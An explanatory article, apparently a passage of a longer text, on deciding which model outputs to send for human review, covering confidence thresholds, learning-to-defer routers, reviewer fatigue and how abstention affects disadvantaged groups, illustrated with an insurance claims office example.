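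An office can check whether its ranking could be improved by training a second model to predict the first model's errors. If the second model finds errors better than the confidence score does, the score leaves out available information.

### Uncertainty that an expert can remove

A confidence threshold treats two documents alike if the claims model has the same chance of being right on each, even if review would help with only one. Suppose that chance is 50%. One document has a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and clerks can only guess too. The other is a clear invoice in a layout the model has rarely processed, which clerks read with their usual 4% error rate. An error costs £200, so accepting the model's answer on either document costs £100 on average. The office pays a clerk £4 for each review. Including the clerk's errors, review costs an average of £12 for the invoice and £104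 for the smudged document.

Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, divide the model's expected loss on an input into two parts. The irreducible loss, I, would remain even if the best available expert answered. The reducible loss, R, is the extra loss from using the model's answer. If consulting the expert costs α and giving no answer costs β, the three options cost:

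- I + R to accept the model's answer
- I + α to ask the expert
- β to abstain, for example by asking the customer for a better copy

The terms for accepting and for asking the expert both include I, so asking is better only when R is greater than α. When I is large, abstaining may be better than either. If a £10 phone call would settle the smudged digit, the office should make the call instead of asking the clerk. How much uncertainty is irreducible depends on the expert, though. A clerk who can look up the date in the policy file can resolve uncertainty that a clerk who sees only the scan cannot.

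One label per input isn't enough to separate the two kinds of loss. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 50% on each of 100 documents, they might all be toss-ups, or half might be clearly yes and half clearly no. Single labels would come out roughly even in both cases. Two independent labels per document would agree about half the time in the first case and every time in the second. Peale and colleagues therefore collect several labels per input, group inputs on which the model gives similar predictions, and estimate I and R for each group.

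Their method clearly beat a threshold on total uncertainty on artificial data designed to contain both kinds of uncertainty. On three real collections, one of images and two of sentence pairs, it made little difference once they had calibrated the model. In those collections, inputs with high total uncertainty also tended to have high irreducible uncertainty, so the two methods ranked inputs similarly. Separating the two kinds is sound in principle, but an office should check that it changes which inputs go to review before paying for several labels on each. The ability to abstain was more useful. On one of the sentence collections, choosing among all three options cost less than choosing between two.

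### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a confidence threshold on a task where the AI was better than the people overall. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to users. Three specially trained raters judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the truth.

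The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33. The AI's answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence score was the share of outputs that agreed with that verdict.

475 people recruited online checked the same sentences without AI help, giving each an average of 5.5 ratings. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority verdicts 80.6%, although the majority figure in an appendix is 84.7%. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences.

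The team then used the human majority verdict wherever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the AI's verdict everywhere else. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, a statistically significant gain over the AI alone.

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 sentences sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Human majority | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Routing at 0.62 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

Coverage was 85% and error capture was about 47%, since about 111 of the AI's 236 errors were on the sentences sent to people. But the human verdicts were wrong on about 80 of those sentences, so total errors fell only from 236 to about 205. People also found the low-confidence sentences harder, which supports the warning that a selective policy can raise the reviewers' error rate. Under the cost condition given earlier, review at these error rates is worthwhile only if checking a sentence costs less than about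 11% of the loss from a wrong verdict, and each check here took several people.

The team chose 0.62 because it was among the thresholds that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. The choice wasn't critical, though, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

Jain and colleagues next tried to improve the human checks by showing raters different parts of the AI's work. They tested nine versions on the low-confidence sentences, with separate groups of raters. Only one significantly improved accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3% for individual ratings. It showed the search results and selected quotations but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. When raters saw the verdict together with the reasoning or the confidence score, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters on sentences the AI had got wrong.

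In a larger run with the evidence-only version, majority verdicts on the 280 sentences were 84.5% accurate, and overall accuracy with routing rose to 91.3%. This run was open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% figure came from the first round of ratings, so some of the difference could be due to practice.

A third round makes that explanation more likely. By then, unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and routing low-confidence sentences to them gave 90.3% accuracy. Routing to raters who were shown only the evidence gave 90.5%, which was not a significant improvement. Showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still beat both the AI alone and people alone. The best threshold for unassisted majority verdicts was now 0.70, but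 it added only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy over 0.62.

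## Training a router that also predicts the human

The people in the Google DeepMind study were less accurate on the sentences where the AI's confidence was low. A confidence threshold doesn't account for this because it uses no information about the reviewer. Learning to defer trains a router on past cases that show how well both the model and the human did. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, who argued in 2018 that people may do no better than the model on its least certain cases. If so, reviewers' time may be better spent on cases where the model is fairly certain but a person is more certain.

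Suppose the claims office's model must sort two letters into theft, fire or water damage, and the clerks have time to review only one. One letter is in Hungarian, which no clerk reads well. The other describes a burst pipe that the customer found after a break-in, and clerks know how the office classifies such claims. An error costs £200 and a review £4, as before.

| Letter | Chance the model is right | Chance a clerk is right | Average cost of accepting | Average cost of review |
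|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 60% | 55% | £80 | £94 |
| Burst pipe | 85% | 97% | £30 | £10 |

A confidence threshold sends the clerk the Hungarian letter, and the two letters together cost £124 on average. If the clerk reviews the burst-pipe letter instead, their average total cost falls to £90.

A router is worth building only if cases like this are fairly common. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove that a confidence threshold is optimal if ranking inputs by the model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the reviewer. The two orders always match when the reviewer has the same error rate on every input. If the clerks did err on 4% of everything, a router could improve on the confidence score only by more accurately ranking inputs by the model's chance of error.

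### The deferral loss

Training needs a single number that measures how badly a policy does. The deferral loss is the average, over all inputs, of

a(x) · 1(m ≠ y) + (1 − a(x)) · (1(h ≠ y) + c/L).

As before, a(x) is 1 for accepting the model's answer and 0 for review, and c and L are the costs of a review and an error. The model's answer is m, the human's is h and the correct one is y. The indicator 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The policy that minimises this loss applies the earlier cost condition with a separate reviewer error rate for each input. At the claims office, it sends an input to the clerk when the clerk's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than c/L, which is 2 percentage points.

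Researchers can't minimise this loss by the usual method, which adjusts the router's parameters a little at a time in whichever direction lowers the loss. The router's decisions are all-or-nothing, so a tiny adjustment usually changes none of them. The loss then stays flat and there is no direction to follow, until a decision flips and the loss jumps. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate, a smooth loss whose minimum leads to the same decisions.

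Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, build on a well-known surrogate that Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published in 2020. It treats "ask a human" as one more possible answer, so the model divides its probability among theft, fire, water and asking. The loss on each training case is

−ln p(correct answer) − 1(h = y) · ln p(ask).

The first term falls as the model puts more probability on the correct answer. The second falls as it puts more on asking, but applies only when the human was right. With enough training, each option's probability becomes proportional to how often it would have been right. For the Hungarian letter those chances are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for the three kinds of damage and 0.55 for asking. Dividing each by their total of 1.55 gives the first row of this table:

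| Letter | Theft | Fire | Water | Ask a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Burst pipe | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

The model keeps the Hungarian letter, because theft has the highest probability, and sends the burst-pipe letter to a human reviewer. This version ignores the cost of a review, but others include it.

Such a surrogate is consistent, which *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* defines to mean that bringing the surrogate towards its minimum also brings the deferral loss towards its own. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves a bound on how fast this happens for a surrogate that separately estimates the class probabilities and each reviewer's chance of being right. With one reviewer and equal weight on the two parts, the deferral loss exceeds its minimum by at most 2.83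 times the square root of the surrogate's excess over its own minimum. If training gets the surrogate within 0.0001 of its minimum, the policy makes at most the equivalent of 28 avoidable errors per 1,000 documents. Halving that limit requires cutting the surrogate's excess to a quarter.

An office can't tell from consistency how many cases it needs to get that close, and a router that is too simple may never get that close.

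### Adding a router to a fixed model

Training the model and router together means the model may not learn to handle the cases that usually go to people. Leitão and colleagues, who work on fraud detection, point out that the model then can't take over those cases when the analysts are away. It also can't give analysts a useful score on the cases they review, which many of them rely on. A two-stage method avoids both problems by training only the router.

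Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) present a recent version in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*. They imagine reweighting the data so that inputs the model gets right count for more, while staying close to the original mix. They do the same for the expert. The density ratio is the model's weight for an input divided by the expert's, and the lower it is, the stronger the case for review.

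In the simplest form, a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong one a weight of e^(−1/γ), where γ limits how far the reweighting can go. With γ at 0.5, the value in their main experiments, a wrong answer has a weight of 0.135. For 100 letters like the Hungarian one, the model's weights add up to 60 + 40 × 0.135 = 65.4 and the clerks' to 61.1, a ratio of 1.07. For 100 like the burst-pipe letter, the totals are 87.0 and 97.4, a ratio of 0.89, so the office should review those first. (The full formula also multiplies every ratio by the same constant, which doesn't affect the order.)

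When a new letter arrives, nobody yet knows whether the model or the clerk would be right, so the router has to estimate the ratio. The router is an ordinary two-way classifier trained on past letters. Each letter appears in the training data twice, once labelled "model" with the model's weight and once labelled "expert" with the expert's weight. The office then sets a threshold on the classifier's score to fit its review budget.

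Soen and colleagues tested the density-ratio method on everyday photographs and medical images, usually with a larger neural network serving as the expert. On clean data it did about as well as a confidence threshold and three other learned routers. Results differed more when the team gave some classes random labels, made some classes rare, or made the expert a specialist. In those tests the density-ratio method generally ranked first or second. A router that directly predicted whether the model or the expert would be right beat it in two settings but failed badly on one set of medical images with a specialist expert.

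Soen and colleagues' consistency guarantee, like most, covers only one review cost. But when they moved the threshold of a trained router, as an office would when its staffing changes, the router still worked well across different review rates.

### Metadata as an input

A router can use any information the office has when a document arrives, including metadata. If the claims office gave it only the source field, it would learn the photo rule. Clerks beat the model by 21 percentage points on photos and 6 on scans, and lose to it by 2 on forms, so photos come first and use up the budget. With the confidence score as a second input, the router would depart from the rule by putting a low-confidence scan ahead of a high-confidence photo.

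Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a router that learned which category of input to send on without being told. Their first model sorted photographs into all the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection with 119 classes for kinds of dog. A second model, trained on all the dog pictures but few of the others, took the place of the human. A confidence threshold wasted part of the budget by sending the second model pictures of other things. The router, a small network whose only input was the first model's class probabilities, learned to send only dogs.

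The router did worse when the second model had seen 8% of the other pictures, which made that model's strengths harder to predict. One version fitted its training data closely but failed on new pictures, although its two hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units. A router can therefore pick up accidental patterns, as a search for weak groups can, but the router's are harder to spot because nobody can read the rule it has learned. If it relies on the source field, it is also vulnerable to falsified sources, as the photo rule is.

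### Predicting only the model's failures

Some routers predict only whether the model will fail and assume the reviewer is equally good on every input. An assessor makes this prediction from the input alone, before the model runs.

In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) tested simple assessors on 41 language models. They turned each question into numbers in four ways and trained three kinds of classifier on each, which gave 492 pairs of model and assessor. The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They scored each assessor by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a question the model gets right above one the model gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most pairs scored close to 0.5, and only a few scored near 0.7.

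The team also measured how many questions a pair could accept while keeping the error rate under a limit. The best pairs accepted a good share at a limit of 20%, which is not hard when the best model answers 75% of all questions correctly. At 10%, the share dropped sharply. The results were even worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems that the assessors had not seen in training, and different pairs performed best there.

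*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports better results from an assessor that isn't given the question's text. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science a question requires. A simple classifier used those ratings and the odds of a lucky guess to predict success. The study compared its predictions for 15 language models with those of a classifier that used a numerical summary of the question's words and those of a language model trained to predict success from the question itself.

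| Assessor's input | AUROC on familiar tasks | AUROC on tasks left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the question's demands | 0.839 | 0.810 |
| Numerical summary of its words | 0.805 | 0.740 |
| Full text, read by a language model | 0.840 | 0.788 |

When the researchers left out whole benchmarks, the ratings assessor's score fell to 0.75, and the other two assessors' scores fell much further. The ratings assessor's largest losses were on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. The scores are probably higher than PredictaBoard's partly because the 20 benchmarks differ so much in difficulty that an assessor can predict many failures just by telling easy benchmarks from hard ones.

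Ratings of a few general features of an input can predict failure on new tasks better than its full text can, which is the useful finding for an office. But these ratings describe the input's content, so they aren't metadata, and another model has to read every input to produce them.

### Escalation in content moderation

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built a router that estimates the chance that a language model is right about whether a post broke a rule. The model could answer yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". The router used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small, to combine the probabilities of those answers, the model's stated confidence and any "inconclusive" verdict. The "inconclusive" answers also help after escalation, since a post with missing evidence needs a senior reviewer and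 an unclear definition means the rule needs improving.

The team compared the router with thresholds on the top-class probability, the margin and the entropy. On 1,680 English texts, the router ranked errors better than any of the thresholds for all seven language models tested. With GPT-4o mini, its AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best threshold. On 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, the router ranked errors better for only three of nine models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, using the router instead of a threshold lowered AUROC from 0.75 to 0.68. Each video test set had about 300 items with 45 errors, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

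Bachar and colleagues report that the expected cost for GPT-4o mini on texts was $132 with the best threshold and $38 with the router. Their formula exaggerates the saving because it leaves out the loss from any error a reviewer catches and then also subtracts that loss.

Going by the published scores, the test set had 150 errors, and the penalty for a review was about 0.64 times the penalty for an undetected error.

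| Policy | Items reviewed | Errors caught | Total cost, in undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Best threshold | 331 | about 117 | about 245 |
| Router | 148 | about 105 | about 140 |

The router caught nearly as many errors as the threshold with less than half the reviews. But at these prices it was only slightly cheaper than having no reviewers, even assuming that reviewers never make mistakes. Review would save more money in an office like the claims office, where a review costs a fiftieth as much as an error.

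### Too few human verdicts

The standard methods need a human verdict on every training case, which few organisations have. Leitão and colleagues give the example of a fraud team that reviews perhaps 5% of purchases. The team could train a second model to guess the missing verdicts, but the reviewed purchases are the ones the fraud model found doubtful, so they are weak evidence of how analysts would do on the rest. The same problem recurs at every update, because the router determines which verdicts the team collects.

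One reply is that a router can learn from far fewer verdicts. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) trained a model to infer each expert's strengths from a few past answers and predict the rest of that expert's answers. With 100 answers per expert on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the combined system was right on about 89% of pictures, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone. That was close to the result of a system trained on every expert's complete answers.

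The experts in this test were simulated. Each was always right on eight of the ten classes and wrong on the other two, a pattern that is easy to detect from 100 answers. A clerk who errs on 4% of documents would make only about four mistakes in 100, too few to show which documents cause them. Ramgolam and colleagues found that the method performs worse when the initial answers are inconsistent, and that it did worse than the classifier alone when experts knew only two classes.

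Another reply is to keep training the router while it is in use. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) describe a router that updates after each case, using feedback only on the option it chose. It sometimes picks an option at random, so that it also learns about options it would otherwise rarely choose. They prove that, under certain assumptions, its total excess loss compared with the best fixed router grows no faster than the number of cases to the power of two-thirds. The upper bound on the average excess loss per case therefore halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold.

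The method still needs feedback on whether each chosen answer was right, including answers from the model. The claims office would therefore have to check some of the model's answers that it accepts. If clerks also read an audit sample without seeing the model's answers, the office could compare the clerks and the model on the same documents.

### Reviewers who differ

A router trained on the average clerk may send a Hungarian letter to the model even though one clerk speaks Hungarian. Predicting each clerk separately solves this but needs more data. Leitão and colleagues point out that if all n analysts in a team review every deferred case, so that the router can compare them, the team handles only 1/n as many cases.

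Ramgolam and colleagues' method reduces this cost by sharing what it learns across experts. It also adapts to new experts, given 50 of their past answers. On CIFAR-10, it did about three percentage points better than a router that treated all experts as one.

Choosing the best person for each case separately can give a poor plan for the team. Suppose Ann is right on 97% of easy documents and 95% of hard ones, while Ben is right on 96% and 80%. Ann is better at both, so a router that looks at one document at a time sends her everything. If there is one document of each kind and each person has time for only one, Ann should take the hard one. The pair then make 0.09 errors on average, compared with 0.23 if they swap. In 2022, Leitão and colleagues found that learning to defer ignored such limits on people's time. A manager can add the limits afterwards by using the router's predictions in an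 ordinary scheduling problem.

### Reviewers who tire

People's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. A router that learned from average accuracy would send too many cases to a tired reviewer and too few to a fresh one.

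In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) give the router a count of the cases the reviewer has already handled. Each deferral adds one to the count, so sending a case now affects how well the reviewer does later. They train the router on whole sessions to maximise total accuracy, with upper and lower limits on the number of deferrals. The router can then save the reviewer's most accurate period for the cases where review helps most. In simulations it was more accurate than earlier methods at the same coverage, including with fatigue patterns that were not used in training. The simulated reviewers' accuracy followed a preset curve, rising as they warmed up and falling as they tired. One reviewer's accuracy rose from 90% to 100% and then fell towards 70%, with no recovery until the next session.

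Mou and colleagues use a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next, to track whether the reviewer's recent answers were right, so they don't have to assume a particular curve. They compared their router with ordinary learned deferral, which ignores time. For the main test, they took accuracy curves from three people who had labelled CIFAR-10 pictures and simulated reviewers who followed those curves over sessions of 50 pictures.

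| Annotator whose curve the reviewer followed | Accuracy of the whole system, ignoring time | Accuracy of the whole system, tracking the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% |

The team also replayed each person's 200 real answers. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

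Most of the benefit came from what the router learned in training about how a session typically goes. Withholding all feedback on the reviewer's answers reduced the benefit by at most 0.36 points. An office whose clerks tire at predictable times could therefore get much of the gain by using only the time of day, perhaps by lowering the review rate late in the day. Feedback mattered more when a reviewer departed from the usual pattern, adding as much as 0.58 points for annotator 454 in a simulated temporary slump.

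On chest X-rays, tracking reviewers who tired over a simulated working week raised the average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 for general cases and from 0.774 to 0.806 for emergency cases. A hospital might see smaller gains, because the researchers exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart. On posts that might contain hate speech, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points. In all the simulations, reviewers' accuracy depended only on when a case arrived, but real fatigue may lower accuracy more on hard cases.

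A router that sends a tired reviewer fewer cases also collects fewer verdicts from them, so it may not detect that the reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check. They also warn that managers could use the record of each reviewer's mistakes to monitor staff, and recommend using the record only for deferral decisions.

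## Which approach catches more errors on familiar data

When two policies send the same number of inputs to review, the one whose inputs have the higher error rate catches more errors. At the claims office, that rate is 25% for phone photos and 30% for low-confidence documents, so the photo rule catches 250 errors a week and the confidence threshold catches 300. The photo rule would catch more if the score ranked documents so much less well that the low-confidence ones contained fewer than 250 errors. But the office records both the source and the score, and there is an old argument for using both.

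### The argument for using both

The argument has four premises:

1. The office knows the true error rate for every combination of source and confidence.
2. Next week's documents have the same mix and the same error rates.
3. Looking up the source and the score costs nothing and doesn't change the document.
4. The office makes the best use of what it knows.

An office that sees both the source and the score can still apply the photo rule by ignoring the score, or the threshold by ignoring the source. Because it has every option the other two offices have, its best policy can't be worse than theirs.

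Decision theorists know this as the value of free information. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, credits the standard proof to I. J. Good in 1967 and finds a version in Frank Ramsey's unpublished notes from the 1920s. The proof compares choosing one action for all cases with choosing the best action for each possible observation. If g(k, j) is the value of action j when the observation is k, weighted by the probability of k, then

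Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j).

Extra information lowers the expected cost only if it could change the decision. Suppose, as before, that an error costs £200 and a review costs £12, including the cost of the clerks' own errors. Without the confidence score, the office accepts all 7,000 online forms and loses £28,000 a week. With the score, it reviews the 400 low-confidence forms for £4,800 and loses £20,000 on the rest, which saves £3,200. The score saves nothing on photos, because even the high-confidence ones are worth reviewing. With no limit on clerks' time, the best policy costs £64,000 a week using source alone, £70,000 using confidence alone and £58,400 using both.

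The third premise can fail when checking something ruins it. Skyrms recalls a comedian who has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. Reading a score doesn't cause this problem.

Since the clerks can review only 1,000 documents, the office ranks the six groups by error rate and works down the list:

| Group | Documents | Errors | Error rate | Reviewed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
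| Low-confidence photos | 300 | 150 | 50% | 300 | 150 |
| Low-confidence scans | 300 | 110 | 37% | 300 | 110 |
| Other photos | 700 | 100 | 14% | 400 | 57 |
| Low-confidence forms | 400 | 40 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Other scans | 1,700 | 90 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Other forms | 6,600 | 100 | 1.5% | 0 | 0 |

This policy catches about 317 errors, compared with 300 for the threshold and 250 for the photo rule. The whole gain over the threshold comes from reviewing 400 high-confidence photos instead of the 400 low-confidence forms.

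### When the office has to estimate the rates

In practice the office estimates these rates from a labelled sample. A sample of 1,000 documents that matched the week's proportions would include 70 of the other photos, with 10 errors, and 40 low-confidence forms, with 4 errors. The Wilson intervals for the error rates are 8% to 24% for the photos and 4% to 23% for the forms. Even if the true rates are those in the table, a sample of this size has nearly a one in four chance of ranking the forms higher. That mistake isn't serious, because the office would then review exactly the low-confidence documents and catch 300 errors, as it would with the threshold.

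Finer groups can cause the office to miss more errors. Suppose the office also divides each group equally among ten branches, and the branch doesn't affect the error rate. The sample now contains three low-confidence scans and three low-confidence photos from each branch. The model will get all three scans right about a quarter of the time, and all three photos right an eighth of the time. The office would then estimate an error rate of zero for those groups and accept without review some of the documents the model is most likely to get wrong. On average it would catch at most 287 errors, fewer than with the confidence threshold alone.

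With a fixed amount of training data, accuracy rises and then falls as measurements are added. Researchers in pattern recognition call this peaking. Hughes published a general mathematical account of it in 1968. According to 37steps' *Hughes phenomenon*, Van Campenhout showed ten years later that the account was flawed because it assumed inconsistent sets of problems for different numbers of groups. Peaking does occur often in practice.

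*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under plausible decision rules, Good's theorem doesn't hold for people with imprecise probabilities. The claims office has imprecise probabilities if it knows only that an error rate lies between 4% and 23%. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the usual reply, that apparent exceptions to the theorem involve a hidden cost of learning. For the claims office, that cost is the labelling needed to estimate 60 rates instead of six.

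Statistical methods can make estimates for small groups more reliable. *SureMap* (2024) starts from two simple estimates: each group's own average, which is unbiased but unreliable for small groups, and the overall average, which is the same for every group. Better methods combine information from different groups. A regression that adds separate effects for source, confidence and branch has 13 numbers to estimate instead of 60, but it will miss a problem that occurs only with, say, scans from one branch. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

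Recent experiments suggest that well-chosen groups add information to a confidence score. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) estimated the chance that each answer from a small language model, Qwen3-8B, was right. They measured the Brier error of these estimates on answers they had not used to fit them. Brier error is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

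| Information used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Score and topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Score, topic and features of the model's reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Topic comes from the question's content, but an office may have something similar on file, such as the type of claim. The reasoning features include whether the model considered several plausible answers. They matter because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out within a group. Among 87 computer-security answers estimated to have a 70% to 80% chance of being right, the model was right on 75%, so the estimates looked accurate. But it was right on only half of the 34 answers where it had considered several plausible answers, and on 91% of the rest.

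These results don't show directly that an office would catch more errors, since a Brier error can fall while the ranking barely changes. Fedorova and colleagues also prove that an extra set of groups can help only if it reveals mistakes that the existing groups miss, and they warn that it may not help even then. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that knowing whether a question is ambiguous made uncertainty scores better at predicting errors across models and datasets. An ambiguous question can have many acceptable answers, so varied answers to it are weaker evidence of a mistake.

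### Rules against a threshold

In the 2023 tests by Ackerman and colleagues, automatically generated rules had a better combined score than a confidence threshold on three of four datasets. The datasets covered census incomes, credit card defaults, the stability of a simulated electrical grid, and the copyists of a twelfth-century Bible from Avila. The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the review budgets ranged up to 20% of records. The tests didn't include a policy that used both rules and a threshold.

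The combined score had three parts: error capture averaged over the budgets (weight 0.6), consistency between random splits of the data (0.2), and the similarity between error capture on the records used to build the rules and on new records (0.2).

Error capture and consistency, which made up 80% of the score, were measured only on the records used to build the rules. This gives the rules an advantage, because the search chose its groups for the errors they contained in those same records. The threshold didn't use the right answers, so it had no such advantage. Suppose a rule catches 50% of errors on the records used to build it and 40% on new ones, while a threshold catches 42% on both. An office would catch more errors in new records with the threshold, but the largest part of the score would favour the rule.

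The results moved roughly in that direction. On the census data, the rules' lead in catching errors was smaller on new records, and across the datasets the policies became more alike.

The exception was the Avila Bible, where the threshold seemed to do better than the best rules. The model misidentified the copyist only 3% of the time, so each set of records used to build rules contained about 100 errors, compared with about 1,100 for the census. Ackerman and colleagues suggest that these were too few errors for the rules to generalise well.

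The comparison is also an imperfect test of provenance rules, because the search wasn't limited to metadata. A rule based only on source and device would have used less information, but it would also have had fewer chances to fit chance patterns in the data.

### Groups that abstention leaves behind

A policy can reduce the total number of errors while doing little for the people who already suffer most of them. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested confidence thresholds on five datasets where models tend to learn shortcuts. One dataset contained chest X-rays of patients with and without fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may be undiagnosed.

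On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models abstained more. The group with the lowest accuracy to begin with had mixed results:

- On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, its accuracy fell.
- On three datasets, including the X-rays, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- On MultiNLI, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the cases. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them widened from 12 to 20 percentage points.

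An uncertainty threshold removes uncertain answers, both right and wrong. This raises accuracy if right answers tend to be more confident than wrong ones. But a model that relies on a shortcut is often confident and wrong when the shortcut fails, and the threshold misses those errors.

To see the effect, give every right answer its confidence as a positive number and every wrong answer its confidence as a negative one. Suppose these numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two groups, centred on 1.5 in one and −0.5 in the other. The model abstains when its confidence is below 1. For 1,000 inputs in each group:

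| Centre of the curve | Right at first | Accuracy at first | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 933 | 93% | 691 | 6 | 99% |
| −0.5 | 309 | 31% | 67 | 309 | 18% |

Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves that includes the bell curve, a stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. A group that starts above 50% can still gain less than others. On all five datasets, the worst group did worse than it would have if the model had accepted the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chosen them without regard to group.

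Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, repeated the test with three newer models that classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. Their confidence score was the margin between the two largest logits. Waterbirds shows birds against land or water backgrounds, and NICO++ shows everyday objects in settings such as grass or dim light. The table gives the highest error rate in any group as target coverage fell from 90% to 70%:

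| Test | OpenAI CLIP | LAION CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, described as "waterbird" or "landbird" | 57.2% to 60.8% | 73.0% to 78.6% | 51.2% to 52.7% |
| Waterbirds, described by species | 30.6% to 24.0% | 30.0% to 21.4% | 6.7% to 3.5% |
| NICO++ | 18.0% to 6.6% | 14.9% to 5.3% | 6.6% to 1.4% |

In all nine cases, the 50% mark predicts whether abstention raises or lowers a group's accuracy. More accurate models can therefore avoid the worst result of 2020, in which abstention lowered a group's accuracy. The finding that abstention widens gaps holds less generally. In five of the six Waterbirds tests, the worst group did clearly worse than it would have if the model had abstained without regard to group. On NICO++, none of the three models showed a clear difference.

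Coverage also differed between groups. At a coverage target of 80%, with birds described by species, the models answered the least-covered group 13 to 22 percentage points less often than the overall rate. Using the largest logit as the score cut this gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised overall error by about 2 points. On NICO++, the same change raised the worst group's error by 5 to 7 points. With OpenAI's model, the change was no better than mixing random noise into the margin, which also evens out coverage. No score was fairer everywhere, and Sahoo and colleagues caution that their groups are backgrounds and settings, not people.

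Jones and colleagues had more success when they changed the model by training it to reduce the loss on whichever group was doing worst. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group at similar rates. This training requires group labels, which gives metadata another use, even in an office that defers on confidence alone.

### Who waits and who gets a wrong record

Studies of abstention usually measure accuracy only on the inputs a model accepts. For a customer, what matters is whether the final record is right and how long it takes. Suppose that people who send the claims office phone photos mostly don't own a computer, so the source stands in for a group of people. If clerks err on 4% of whatever they review, the policies affect customers as follows:

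| Policy | Photos reviewed | Photo records wrong | Scans reviewed | Scan records wrong | Forms reviewed | Form records wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo rule | 100% | 4.0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Confidence threshold | 30% | 11.2% | 15% | 5.1% | 6% | 1.7% |
| Ranking six groups | 70% | 7.1% | 15% | 5.1% | 0% | 2.0% |

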